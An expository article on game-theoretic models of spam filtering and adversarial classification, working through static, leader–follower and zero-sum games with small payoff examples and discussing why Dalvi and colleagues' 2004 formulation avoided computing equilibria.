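# Static and dynamic games between a classifier and an adversary: who moves first, and what each assumes about the other

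## Background: a classifier whose inputs react to it

Adversarial classification is the task of separating harmful inputs from harmless ones while someone alters the harmful ones to avoid detection. In the usual example, email spam, a provider trains a filter on old messages that people have marked as spam or legitimate, and the filter labels new mail by its resemblance to those messages. Spammers earn nothing from mail that never arrives, so they rewrite their messages to get past the filter. More of the new spam then gets through, even though the filter still fits the old mail.

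*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes how spammers adapted to naive Bayes filters, which treat each word of a message as a separate piece of evidence and add the evidence up. The filters did well at first, but spammers then inserted words typical of legitimate mail and broke up telltale words with punctuation. When providers changed their filters to catch these tricks, spammers found new ones. According to Fawcett's *"In vivo" spam filtering*, early spam had predictable subject lines that a simple rule could catch. Once filters also scanned the body, spammers wrote "v.ia.g.ra" or split words with HTML comments that the recipient never sees. Some filters then began to strip out the stray marks and count them as further evidence of spam. *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025) reports that some filter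 rules still need frequent updates because spammers keep devising ways around them. Dalvi and colleagues list similar arms races in fraud detection, network intrusion and web search, where site owners adjust their pages to climb the rankings.

### Drift and adaptation

Spam would change even if nobody filtered it. Machine-learning researchers use the term concept drift for changes over time in the data that a model labels, and Fawcett shows that much of the drift in spam has causes unrelated to filters. The "Nigerian money" scam came into fashion and declined after arrests. In April 2003 a flood of messages advertised playing cards of "Iraq's Most Wanted", and the words peculiar to that campaign soon lost most of their value for identifying spam. The word "christmas" appears much more often late in the year. A provider can deal with much of this drift by retraining on recent mail.

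Methods built for concept drift let the data change over time but, as Dalvi and colleagues point out, they do not let the change depend on the classifier. Ordinary drift makes the distribution of messages a function of time, $p_t(x)$, while adaptation by spammers makes it a function of the deployed filter $C$ as well, $p_t(x; C)$. A provider that compares two candidate filters on last month's mail is therefore testing them on messages that spammers wrote for a third filter, the one running last month. It does not yet have the messages that spammers would write in response to either candidate.

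Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, list three distinguishing characteristics of adversarial drift. It affects only the malicious class, it depends on the deployed classifier (which the adversary has usually probed), and it is meant to make that classifier fail. Because different classifiers lead to different evasions, the designer has some influence over how the adversary adapts. Sethi and Kantardzic would even accept a classifier that is slightly easier to evade, if the evasion remains detectable. They most want to avoid an adversary who has learned enough about legitimate data to copy it perfectly, because retraining on the same features then cannot separate the two classes.

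It is rarely possible to tell from field records whether a classifier's inputs changed independently of it (drift) or in response to it (adaptation). *SpamDam* (2024), a study of text-message spam, tested a detector on messages from later years. The detector's recall, the share of spam it caught, was about 78% for early 2019, 83% for early 2021 and 71% for early 2022. Either new scams or deliberate evasion could have produced these figures.

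Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, avoided this problem by holding the period fixed. They trained an ordinary filter on 200 spam and 200 legitimate emails, then scored it on other emails from the same period, once unaltered and once after a simulated sender had transformed them. The score was the F-measure, which combines recall with the share of flagged messages that are spam; a perfect filter scores 1. The average score fell from 0.957 to 0.912 on mail from a commercial provider, from 0.961 to 0.903 on a private collection, and by about 0.03 on two public collections. Drift cannot explain these drops, but results from a simulated sender don't show what real spammers do.

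### The vocabulary of games

The best filter depends on the mail, and the best way to write spam depends on the filter. *Game Theory* (Bonanno, 2015) describes game theory as a formal language for situations in which several players take actions that affect each other. Most games in this literature have two players. The *classifier*, also called the learner, defender or decision-maker, chooses the rule for labelling inputs. Here, it is the email provider. The *adversary*, also called the attacker or the data generator, changes inputs to get them labelled as harmless. This player often represents several parties. Brückner and colleagues, for example, treat all senders, honest and abusive, as one player.

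A *strategy* is a player's complete plan, covering every point at which they may have to choose. "Misspell the product name in every message" is a strategy for a spammer who has to write without seeing the filter. A *payoff* is a number that expresses how good an outcome is for a player. The spammer's payoff might be sales from delivered messages minus the cost of rewriting them. Bonanno stresses that a game must also specify how each player ranks the outcomes, because players, choices and outcomes alone don't let us conclude anything about rational play. For example, a spammer who wants sales won't garble an offer so badly that nobody can read it, but one who only wants to clog inboxes might.

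A *best response* is the strategy that earns a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. If a spammer knows that a filter blocks one spelling of a drug's name, the best response may be to switch to the easiest other spelling that customers still recognise.

In a *static game*, each player chooses without seeing the other's choice, as when a provider settles on a filter update while a spammer drafts the next campaign. It is also called a simultaneous-move game, a slightly misleading name. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015), simultaneity is an assumption about what the players know of each other's choices, regardless of when they choose. If the spammer writes a week after the update but cannot find out anything about it, the game is still static.

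A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies in which each is a best response to the other. Write $U_C(c, a)$ for the classifier's payoff and $U_A(c, a)$ for the adversary's when the classifier plays $c$ and the adversary plays $a$. The pair $(c^*, a^*)$ is a Nash equilibrium if

$$U_C(c^*, a^*) \ge U_C(c, a^*) \text{ for every } c, \qquad U_A(c^*, a^*) \ge U_A(c^*, a) \text{ for every } a.$$

In the spam case, the provider would keep its filter and the spammer would keep its templates, even after each saw exactly what the other was using.

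Sometimes no pair of fixed choices has this property. Suppose a provider can thoroughly check either links or attachments, but not both, and the spammer can hide an offer in either. If the provider always checks one, the spammer will use the other, and the provider will then want to switch. Each side can instead use a *mixed strategy*, a choice made at random with fixed probabilities. If links and attachments matter equally to both sides, each side tosses a fair coin, and neither can gain by doing anything else. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives the general result, proved by John Nash in 1950, that every static game with finitely many strategies has at least one equilibrium if the players may randomise.

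In a *zero-sum game*, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. Spam filtering is not quite zero-sum, because a provider that blocks a customer's invoice by mistake suffers a loss and the spammer gains nothing from it. Brückner and colleagues regard the zero-sum assumption as often too pessimistic, because a fraudster pursues profit and damages the filter only as a means to it.

A *dynamic game* has an order of moves, and a later mover may know what an earlier one did. For example, a spammer might send test messages to their own account, see which ones reach the inbox, and only then write the campaign. A strategy therefore has to assign an action to every possible history of play after which it is that player's turn, a formal definition that *Extending Games beyond the Finite Horizon* (2025) restates. If a provider has three possible filters and a spammer has two possible templates,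 a spammer who cannot see the filter has two strategies, one per template. A spammer who can see it must choose a template for each of the three filters, and so has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 strategies.

The *leader–follower game*, or Stackelberg game, is the most important dynamic game for classification. One player commits to a move, and the other sees it and responds. For example, a provider deploys a spam filter, and a spammer studies it and adapts. In *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, Brückner and Scheffer (2011) describe it as one of the simplest dynamic games and its equilibrium as a special case of subgame-perfect equilibrium.

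A *subgame-perfect equilibrium* requires every later move to be optimal after every possible earlier move, including moves that nobody makes. This rules out empty threats. For example, a spammer might threaten to answer any stricter filter with a flood of mail, sent at a heavy loss. If the provider believes the threat and keeps its lax filter, the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium, since the spammer never has to send the flood. But if the provider did tighten the filter, the spammer would do better to give up than to send mail at a loss, so the equilibrium is not subgame perfect.

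### What each player knows about the other

*Complete information* means that each player knows both players' payoffs and available actions. The spammer knows what a wrongly blocked invoice costs the provider, and the provider knows what the spammer earns per delivered message and pays per rewritten one. The players can still be uncertain about other things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes uncertainty about a game's structure, which includes the payoffs, from uncertainty about which moves the players have made, what the others will do, and what they are thinking.

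A spammer may know the provider's costs exactly but not which filter is running, or have a stolen copy of the filter but not know the costs. The spammer can't infer from either what the provider believes about spammers, and that belief can determine the provider's next move. Two providers with identical payoffs will choose different filters if one expects spammers to tamper with the mail and the other expects no tampering. A spammer who knows the payoffs but misjudges the provider's belief will therefore prepare for the wrong filter.

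Usage also varies between papers. Dalvi and colleagues use "complete information" more broadly than the textbook term, because their assumption also gives the adversary the filter trained on untampered data. They separately assume that the adversary thinks the classifier is unaware of it.

### Three meanings of "dynamic"

Writers on adversarial classification use "dynamic" for at least three different arrangements. The key feature of a leader–follower game is that the spammer sees the deployed filter before acting, and the provider chooses the filter knowing this.

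In the 2004 game, the players move in sequence, each acting on a belief about the other. The classifier starts with a filter built on the assumption that the data is untampered, the adversary plans against that filter, and the classifier then deploys a new filter against the plan. The adversary does not anticipate this last move, as a player in a subgame-perfect equilibrium would. Surveys have had trouble classifying this game. Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi, in *A survey of game theoretic approach for adversarial machine learning*, classify it as a simultaneous game. Dasgupta and Collins (2019), in *A Survey of Game Theoretic Approaches for Adversarial Machine Learning*, list it as zero-sum and write that both players use a Nash equilibrium strategy, although Dalvi and colleagues chose not to build their method on equilibrium play.

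"Dynamic" can also mean that the players meet again and again, with a new filter and a new campaign each month. Repetition says nothing about who sees what within a round. If the provider can add each campaign to its training data and update the filter, Brückner and colleagues recommend modelling the contest as a static game played repeatedly. So a long-running arms race can consist entirely of static games, and a leader–follower game can be over after one move by each side. (Sethi and Kantardzic use the words differently again, for defences: their static measures make an attack harder to begin, and their dynamic measures detect it and recover.)

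### A short chronology

Game theory is much older than its use on spam. Bonanno dates its beginnings to work by Ernst Zermelo in 1913 and John von Neumann in 1928, and its breakthrough to the book that von Neumann published with Oskar Morgenstern in 1944. Nash's papers followed in 1950–51. In 1967–68 John Harsanyi developed the theory of games in which players are unsure of things such as each other's payoffs.

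Zero-sum models of classification, in which the classifier prepares for the worst case, go back at least to 2002. Dalvi and colleagues published their game between a cost-sensitive classifier and a cost-sensitive adversary in 2004. In *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games* (2009), Brückner and Scheffer studied games in which the two sides move simultaneously and their interests conflict but are not exact opposites. In 2011 they turned to the leader–follower game, in which the classifier moves first. They returned to the static game in a 2012 paper with Christian Kanzow.

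## What the order of moves and the players' beliefs change: a two-by-two example

A model of a contest between a classifier and an adversary must specify who commits first, what the other side sees before moving, and what each side believes about the other. Changing these assumptions can change the outcome even if the actions and payoffs stay the same. A spam game with two filters and two kinds of message is small enough to solve by hand under each set of assumptions.

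### The game

An email provider chooses between two filters. The narrow filter blocks only plain spam, while the broad filter blocks all spam but also some legitimate mail, which lowers the provider's payoff by 4. A spammer sends either plain or disguised spam, and disguising it lowers the spammer's payoff by 3. Delivered spam raises the spammer's payoff by 10 and lowers the provider's by 10. In each cell below, the provider's payoff comes first.

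| | Plain spam | Disguised spam |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow filter** | 0, 0 | −10, 7 |
| **Broad filter** | −4, 0 | −4, −3 |

Spam gets through only when the spammer disguises it and the provider runs the narrow filter. The spammer then earns 10 − 3 = 7. Under the broad filter, disguised spam is blocked and the spammer loses 3.

Suppose the provider starts with the narrow filter. The spammer's best response is to disguise, for 7 instead of 0. The provider's best response to disguised spam is the broad filter, which costs it 4 instead of 10. The spammer then goes back to plain spam to save the 3, and the provider goes back to the narrow filter to save the 4:

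narrow → disguised → broad → plain → narrow

In every cell of the table, one player would rather switch, so the game has no pure Nash equilibrium, meaning an equilibrium in fixed choices. Two players who kept responding to each other's last move would cycle through the cells forever.

### Neither side sees the other's choice

In the static game, both sides have to randomise. Let $p$ be the probability that the provider uses the broad filter and $q$ the probability that the spammer disguises. Disguised spam earns the spammer $10(1-p) - 3 = 7 - 10p$ on average, and plain spam earns 0. The spammer will mix the two only if they earn the same, so $p = 0.7$. The narrow filter gives the provider $-10q$ on average and the broad one gives −4, so the provider will mix only if $q = 0.4$. At this equilibrium the provider gets −4 and the spammer 0.

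In equilibrium, each side's probability depends on the other side's payoffs. If the provider loses 6 instead of 4 from a false positive, it still uses the broad filter 70% of the time, but the spammer disguises its messages 60% of the time instead of 40%.

The provider could also get −4 by always using the broad filter, whatever the spammer did. This is safer than the equilibrium mix, which yields −5.8 against a spammer who disguises everything. But it isn't an equilibrium strategy, because the spammer would respond with plain spam and the provider would then want the narrow filter.

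### The provider commits first

Now suppose the provider deploys one filter and the spammer can test it before writing. The narrow filter leads to disguised spam and a payoff of −10 for the provider, while the broad filter leads to plain spam and a payoff of −4. The provider therefore picks the broad filter, so the payoffs are (−4, 0), the same as in the static game.

In other games, a player does worse by committing to a fixed choice that the opponent can see. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a defender who places sensors in a network and an attacker who picks routes through it. In the smallest example, two routes lead to two targets and the defender has one perfect sensor. The defender loses 1 for each attack it misses and gains 1 for each it detects. The attacker gains 3 from an undetected attack and loses 1 from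 a detected one. An attacker who sees the sensor takes the other route, so the defender gets −1. If the defender instead places the sensor by a coin toss and hides the result, the attacker does best to use both routes at once. The sensor then catches one attack and misses the other, so the defender gets 0.

The email provider can do better than −4 by committing to a probability and letting the spammer see it. For example, it could announce that it applies the broad filter to a randomly chosen share $p$ of incoming messages. A spammer with enough test accounts could confirm $p$ but could not predict which filter any one message will get. If $p$ is above 0.7, disguising spam loses money on average, so the spammer sends plain spam. The provider then loses only from false positives and gets $-4p$, which is about −2.8 when $p$ is just above 0.7. If $p$ is below 0.7, the spammer disguises everything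 and the provider gets $-10(1-p) - 4p$, which is less than −5.8.

At exactly 70% the spammer is indifferent between the two kinds of spam, and the provider gets −2.8 or −5.8 depending on which kind the spammer sends. The usual solution assumes that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. Without this assumption the provider has no best choice, since 71% is better than 72%, 70.1% is better than 71%, and so on. In practice this hardly matters, because the provider can break the tie itself by choosing slightly more than 70%, which lowers its payoff only slightly.

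The provider uses almost the same probability here as in the static game. It gains because the spammer, who disguised 40% of the time in the static game, now never does. Something similar happens in inspection games, in which an inspector with a limited number of inspections tries to deter violations. According to von Stengel's *Recursive inspection games* (2016), an inspector who commits publicly uses the same randomised schedule as one who does not, but the other player, who would otherwise mix legal and illegal acts, acts legally as long as inspections remain.

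Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, proved that in two-player games with finitely many actions, a leader who can commit to a mixed strategy does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game. Lin and colleagues give a short argument for their own game that also applies here. The leader can announce its equilibrium mix. Every action the follower uses in equilibrium is a best response to that mix, and if ties are broken in the leader's favour, the follower picks the one that is best for the leader. The leader then gets at least its equilibrium payoff, which is the average over those actions. In the spam game, the average is 0.6 × (−2.8) + 0.4 × (−5.8) = −4, and the leader's best payoff is −2.8. Von Stengel and Zamir also found that most of their conclusions fail with three or more players, so a provider facing several independent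 spammers can't assume it has this advantage.

The advantage also disappears if the spammer can see each random draw. Suppose the provider picks a filter at random every morning, and the spammer tests it before sending. The spammer will disguise its spam on days with the narrow filter and send plain spam on days with the broad one. If the provider uses the broad filter on 70% of days, it averages −5.8, which is worse than using that filter every day.

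Kroer (2024), in *AI, Games, and Markets*, lists three easily criticised assumptions in leader–follower models of security: the attacker observes the defender's strategy perfectly, the defender knows the attacker's payoffs, and the attacker is perfectly rational. In the spam game, the provider's payoff can fall considerably if either of the first two is wrong. If the provider uses the broad filter 71% of the time but the spammer estimates 68%, the spammer disguises and the provider gets about −5.7. The same happens if disguise actually lowers the spammer's payoff by 2, because the spammer then disguises whenever the provider uses the broad filter less than 80% of the time. A provider that used it 85% of the time would be safe against both errors together and still get −3.4.

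### The spammer commits first

A spammer might have to prepare a campaign in advance, while the provider can look at the first messages before choosing a filter. If the spammer commits to plain spam, the provider picks the narrow filter and both get 0. If the spammer commits to disguise, the provider picks the broad filter and the payoffs are (−4, −3). The spammer therefore chooses plain spam, which gives the provider its best outcome.

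The spammer can also gain by committing to disguise its spam with a fixed probability. As long as that probability is below 40%, the provider loses less than 4 with the narrow filter and has no reason to switch. Just below 40%, the spammer's payoff is about 0.4 × 7 = 2.8 and the provider's is about −4.

Whether the provider should want to lead therefore depends on what the spammer could commit to as leader. Leading with a probability gives the provider about −2.8. Following gives it 0 if the spammer can commit only to a fixed choice, but about −4 if the spammer can commit to a probability. This is consistent with the theorem, which compares leading only with simultaneous play. Leshem and Tabbach studied an enforcement authority and an offender, either of whom may lead, and found that committing first is not always in the authority's interest. The players also may not be free to choose their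 roles. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) argue in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* that the order depends on how often each side updates.

### One side is wrong about the other

In all of these cases, each side judges the other correctly. Now suppose the provider does not know that the spammer can adapt. Its old mail contains only plain spam, so it installs the narrow filter. A spammer who knows this disguises the next campaign, and the payoffs are (−10, 7), the worst outcome for the provider and the best for the spammer.

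Suppose instead that the provider works out what the spammer is planning. The spammer still thinks the provider is unaware and sends disguised spam, but the provider has installed the broad filter. The payoffs are (−4, −3), so the spammer loses 3 after expecting to earn 7. The 2004 game by Dalvi and colleagues has this pattern of beliefs.

A spammer who moved first and knew that the provider would respond could also bring about (−4, −3), but would never choose to, since plain spam earns 0. This outcome requires a mistaken belief, and it won't last once the spammer discovers the broad filter. A spammer who anticipated the provider's plan would send plain spam, and a provider who foresaw that would return to the narrow filter. The players' reasoning then follows the same loop as their moves did, and level-k models specify how many steps each player takes.

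Predicting correctly gives the provider −4, which is 6 better than it gets when unaware. It would also get −4 by installing the broad filter without predicting anything. With more filters to choose from, the prediction could help more, because the provider could tailor the filter to the expected disguise.

| What each side sees or believes | Filter | Spam | Provider | Spammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
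| Neither sees the other's choice | Broad 70% of the time | Disguised 40% of the time | −4 | 0 |
| Spammer sees a fixed filter | Broad | Plain | −4 | 0 |
| Spammer sees the provider's probability | Broad just over 70% of the time | Plain | about −2.8 | 0 |
| Provider sees a fixed kind of spam | Narrow | Plain | 0 | 0 |
| Provider sees the spammer's probability | Narrow | Disguised just under 40% of the time | about −4 | about 2.8 |
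| Provider is unaware, and the spammer knows it | Narrow | Disguised | −10 | 7 |
| Spammer wrongly thinks the provider is unaware, and the provider knows it | Broad | Disguised | −4 | −3 |

The provider gets −4 or very close to it in four of the seven rows, although the share of spam that is disguised in those rows ranges from 0% to 100%.

### When the order does not matter

In a zero-sum game that has an equilibrium, both sides get the same payoffs whoever moves first. Let $L(c, a)$ be the classifier's loss and the adversary's gain. If the classifier commits first, the adversary will respond with whatever makes the loss largest, so the classifier picks the $c$ for which this maximum is smallest. If the adversary commits first, the roles are reversed. The min-max inequality compares the two results:

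$$\max_a \min_c L(c, a) \;\le\; \min_c \max_a L(c, a).$$

The left side is the loss when the adversary leads, and the right side is the loss when the classifier leads. To see why the inequality holds, take any classifier $c'$ and any attack $a'$. Then

$$\min_c L(c, a') \le L(c', a') \le \max_a L(c', a).$$

This is true for every pair, including the attack that makes the left end largest and the classifier that makes the right end smallest. So in a zero-sum game, the classifier never loses more by moving second.

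If a pair of fixed choices $(c^*, a^*)$ is an equilibrium, the two sides of the inequality are equal, so neither player does worse by moving first than by moving second. The classifier loses at most $L(c^*, a^*)$ if it commits to $c^*$, and the adversary gains at least that much if it commits to $a^*$.

The spam game becomes zero-sum if the spammer only wants to hurt the provider and doesn't care what disguise costs. With the narrow filter, the provider still loses 0 to undisguised spam and 10 to disguised spam. With the broad filter, it loses 4 either way. Each loss is now the spammer's gain. The broad filter and disguised spam then form an equilibrium, and the provider loses 4 whoever moves first. Committing to a visible probability no longer helps, because it worked by making disguise unprofitable. A modeller who assumes a zero-sum game just to be safe will therefore always recommend the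 broad filter. Against a spammer who wants money, the provider then loses 4 instead of the 2.8 it would lose by committing.

Many zero-sum games have no equilibrium in fixed choices. If such a game has finitely many choices, the inequality is strict, and each side would rather see the other's fixed choice before making its own. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example in which each input is a number. Half of the inputs are negatives at 0. The other half are positives, split evenly between −1 and 1. The attacker can move any input by up to 1, and the classifier has two rules to choose from: label everything below −1/2 as positive, or label everything above 1/2 as positive.

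An attacker who knows the rule can force an error rate of 100% by moving the positives to 0 and the negatives into the region that the rule labels positive. If the attacker has to commit first and always moves the negatives to 1, the classifier uses the rule that labels inputs on the left positive. This rule gets all the negatives right, so the error rate is 50%. If each side chooses between its two options by tossing a fair coin, the error rate is 75%, and neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy.

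Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 shows that the two sides of the inequality are equal in every zero-sum game with finitely many choices if both players may randomise, using mixed strategies. A follower who sees the leader's probabilities, but not the draw, then gains no advantage. Meunier and colleagues proved a version for classifiers and attacks with infinitely many options, provided the loss is bounded and meets a mild continuity condition. An optimal random mix of classifiers may not exist in their setting, but the designer can get arbitrarily close to the optimal loss.

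Designers usually deploy one neural network instead of a random mix of several, so Gao, Liu and Yu (2022), in *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game*, prefer the leader–follower model. They prove that an equilibrium exists when the classifier leads with a fixed network, whereas the simultaneous game may have none without randomisation. They also show that the classifier's loss is at least as high in this game as in the mixed equilibrium of the simultaneous game, where it is at least as high as when the adversary leads with a fixed attack. A designer who commits to a single visible network may therefore incur a higher loss than by randomising. Gao and colleagues leave practical methods for mixed strategies to future research.

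## Why the 2004 formulation did not solve for a simultaneous-move equilibrium

With two filters and two kinds of spam, a reader can find the equilibrium by hand. The game that Dalvi and colleagues defined in 2004 has the same structure but allows every possible filter and every possible way of rewriting a message. They stated that an equilibrium exists in one special case, but gave three reasons for not basing their method on finding an equilibrium.

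### The game

An input consists of *features* $X_1, \dots, X_n$, such as whether an email contains a particular word. One complete set of values, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$, is an *instance*. Each instance is either malicious (+) or innocent (−), and $P(x, y)$ is the probability that an untampered instance has the values $x$ and the true class $y$.

The classifier chooses a function $C$ that labels every instance + or −. The adversary chooses a function $A$ that turns a malicious instance $x$ into $A(x)$, which may be $x$ itself. The adversary cannot change innocent instances, so $A(x) = x$ for those. The classifier sees only $A(x)$, so its label is $C(A(x))$.

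| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the 2004 spam experiments |
|---|---|---|
| $u_C(\hat y, y)$ | Classifier's utility from giving the label $\hat y$ to an instance of class $y$ | 1 for a correct label, −1 for missed spam, and −10, −100 or −1000 for blocked legitimate mail |
| $V_i$ | Classifier's cost of measuring feature $X_i$ | Negligible |
| $u_A(\hat y, y)$ | Adversary's utility when an instance of class $y$ gets the label $\hat y$ | 20 for delivered spam, otherwise 0 |
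| $W_i(x_i, x_i')$ | Adversary's cost of changing feature $X_i$ from $x_i$ to $x_i'$ | For example, 1 per added word |

Checking an email for a word costs almost nothing, but in counter-terrorism a single measurement can require many staff and expensive equipment. The classifier may therefore skip some features, and $X_C(x)$ is the set that it measures. The adversary's total cost $W(x, x')$ is the sum of its costs for the individual features. The expected utilities are

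$$U_C = \sum_{(x,y)} P(x,y)\Big[u_C\big(C(A(x)), y\big) - \sum_{X_i \in X_C(x)} V_i\Big],$$

$$U_A = \sum_{(x,y)} P(x,y)\Big[u_A\big(C(A(x)), y\big) - W\big(x, A(x)\big)\Big].$$

Each formula averages a player's utility over all instances and subtracts that player's costs. For example, if delivering a message is worth 20 to a spammer and each added word costs 1, a spammer who has to add seven words earns 20 − 7 = 13. If the message needed more than 20 extra words, the spammer would leave it unchanged. Both formulas contain both $C$ and $A$, so neither player can generally choose its best strategy without assuming something about the other.

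### The existence theorem

Dalvi and colleagues state one theorem about equilibrium. Suppose that, for any two instances $x$ and $x'$, the adversary either can change $x$ into $x'$ at a cost of 1 or cannot make the change at all. The game then always has a Nash equilibrium, and an algorithm can find it in time polynomial in the number of instances. They omit the proof for lack of space.

This cost model is crude because it assigns the same cost to adding one word as to rewriting the whole message. The time bound is also less useful than it sounds, because $n$ yes-or-no features give $2^n$ instances, so an algorithm that is polynomial in the number of instances can still be exponential in the number of features. *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) describes a spam experiment whose features are the presence or absence of 54 words, which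 gives $2^{54}$ possible emails, or about 18 quadrillion.

### Three reasons against using equilibrium

To calculate the equilibrium, the players would need the exact probability of every instance, which they don't have in practice. The experiment with 54 words used 4,601 emails, so almost none of the 18 quadrillion possible emails occur in its data.

The calculation would also take far too long. A classifier assigns a label to every instance. Five yes-or-no features give $2^5 = 32$ instances, and with two possible labels for each there are $2^{32}$ classifiers, about 4.3 billion. A sixth feature raises the number to $2^{64}$, about 18 quintillion. With $n$ features there are $2^{2^n}$ classifiers, so the number grows doubly exponentially. The adversary can have even more options. If it can turn any instance into any other, five features allow $32^{32}$ different functions $A$, about $1.5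 \times 10^{48}$.

The number of actions in the game is doubly exponential in the number of features. For games that are not zero-sum, the best algorithms Dalvi and colleagues knew of take time exponential in the number of actions in the worst case, and so triply exponential in the number of features. They also considered correlated equilibrium, a looser solution in which a shared random signal can coordinate the players. Algorithms exist that find one in time polynomial in the number of actions, but this is still doubly exponential in the number of features.

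According to *Ergodic Deviation-Robust Equilibrium under Mirror Descent Learning in Finite Games* (2026), even approximating a Nash equilibrium of a general two-player game is PPAD-complete, meaning it is among the hardest of a class of problems that always have a solution but no known efficient algorithm. An efficient algorithm would still be little help if it had to read the whole payoff table, which has 4.3 billion rows for just five features.

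Dalvi and colleagues' third reason was that equilibrium assumes optimal play on both sides, which they thought "highly unrealistic" for their problem. When the opponent plays differently, they wrote, standard game theory offers no guidance. Later accounts sometimes omit this reason. The review *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), for example, explains their choice only by the difficulty of computing equilibria.

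### The sequence they used instead

Dalvi and colleagues wanted more realistic assumptions, so they had the players move in turn. The classifier starts with $C_0$, the best filter for untampered data (naive Bayes in their paper). The adversary adopts $A_1$, its best response to $C_0$, and the classifier then adopts $C_1$, its best response to $A_1$.

At each step, one player optimises against a fixed opponent, which is much easier than finding an equilibrium. Once the adversary's strategy $A_1$ is fixed and the classifier has decided which features to measure, it can choose the best label for each instance separately. With five binary features there are 32 possible instances, so the classifier makes 32 choices between two labels instead of comparing all $2^{32}$ (about 4.3 billion) possible classifiers. In practice, it has to label only the messages that arrive. The adversary can also search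 for the lowest-cost successful change to each malicious instance separately.

The players could continue in this way indefinitely, but the 2004 paper mostly stops after one move by each side against the initial filter. *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* calls the procedure "forward myopic", which is fair because each player responds to the last move without considering the next. Dalvi and colleagues saw some similarity to evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread through a population. They did not adopt it because it assumes, among other things, an infinite population of players who meet at random.

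### Why the result need not be an equilibrium

$C_1$ is by construction a best response to $A_1$. In a Nash equilibrium, $A_1$ would also have to be a best response to $C_1$, but the adversary chose $A_1$ as a response to $C_0$, which the classifier no longer uses.

A small example has 100 emails and a single feature, whether the email contains the word "meeting". None of the 60 spam messages contains it, but 35 of the 40 legitimate messages do. The classifier gains 1 point for each correct label and loses 1 for each wrong one. The spammer gains 2 points for each spam message delivered and loses 1 for each message to which it adds the word.

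The unaware classifier $C_0$ blocks mail without the word and delivers mail with it. The spammer responds by adding the word to all 60 spam messages. The word now appears in those 60 and in 35 legitimate messages, while the 5 messages without it are all legitimate. The classifier's best response, $C_1$, is therefore the reverse of $C_0$: block mail with the word and deliver mail without it. The table gives the totals for all 100 emails, with the classifier's payoff first.

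| | Spam left as it is | Word added to all spam |
|---|---|---|
| **$C_0$: block mail without the word** | 90, 0 | −30, 60 |
| **$C_1$: block mail with the word** | −90, 120 | 30, −60 |

The sequence ends in the bottom right cell. If the spammer found out about $C_1$, it would stop adding the word, and all of its spam would get through unmodified. The classifier would then do better to return to $C_0$, and the cycle would start again. When Dalvi and colleagues simulated repeated play with a spammer who could only add words, the two sides similarly never reached an equilibrium, and the classifier's average utility alternated between two values.

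The example has an equilibrium in mixed strategies but none in fixed choices, even if the classifier may also block everything or deliver everything. In the mixed equilibrium, the classifier blocks all mail without the word and blocks each message with it with probability 1/2. The spammer adds the word to each of its 60 messages with probability 7/12, or to 35 on average. Mail with the word is then half spam and half legitimate, so blocking and delivering it are equally good for the classifier. The spammer earns 0 on average with or without the word. The classifier's average total is 20, which is less than it gets from $C_1$ while the spammer remains mistaken.

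The spammer's only possible change costs 1, so the example meets the condition of the existence theorem. The theorem can therefore be true only if it includes mixed strategies. But Nash's general result already guarantees a mixed equilibrium when there are finitely many instances, so the theorem's contribution is the bound on computing time.

Sometimes the sequence ends in an equilibrium. If adding the word cost more than 2, the spammer would leave its messages alone, $C_1$ would be the same as $C_0$, and neither side would want to change. In general, though, the method finds best responses, not equilibria. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2016) criticises it for this, because it lets each player adapt only once.

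### Does the computational reason hold?

The figure of 4.3 billion matters only if the classifier may label every instance as it likes and the algorithm treats each complete set of labels as a separate action. Later researchers avoided one or the other of these conditions. Brückner and colleagues restricted the classifier to a vector of weights, one for each feature or combination of features it uses. They proved that an equilibrium in fixed choices exists if, among other conditions, both players' losses are smooth and convex. Naive Bayes is also a restricted family. It adds up a score for each feature, so it cannot, for example, block exactly those messages that contain one of two words but not both. The 2004 method therefore starts from a much smaller set of classifiers than the one counted in the paper, although $C_1$ need not belong to that smaller set.

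Dritsoula and colleagues kept all the classifiers but observed that the payoffs in their game depend only on the probability of blocking each instance, which for five features means 32 probabilities. They also showed that the classifier loses nothing by mixing only threshold rules, of which there are at most 33. Unlike in the 2004 game, the attacker can choose any instance and keeps its reward even if the classifier detects it. They note that this does not fit ordinary spam filtering.

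The same approach also works for the 2004 game if measuring features is free. Let $d(x')$ be the probability that the classifier blocks instance $x'$, and $a(x' \mid x)$ the probability that the adversary turns the malicious instance $x$ into $x'$. Let $g_C$ be the classifier's gain from catching a malicious instance instead of missing it, $g_A$ the adversary's gain from getting one through, and $f$ the classifier's loss from blocking an innocent one. Now define

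$$Z = \sum_{x,x'} P(x,+)\,a(x' \mid x)\left[d(x') + \frac{W(x,x')}{g_A}\right] - \frac{f}{g_C}\sum_{x} P(x,-)\,d(x).$$

The classifier's expected utility is $g_C Z$ plus terms that the classifier cannot influence, and the adversary's is $-g_A Z$ plus terms that the adversary cannot influence. The classifier therefore maximises $Z$ and the adversary minimises it, so the equilibria are the same as those of a zero-sum game over $Z$. Linear programming can solve that game in time polynomial in the number of instances, whatever the costs of the changes. With five features, the program has 64 unknowns and about a thousand constraints.

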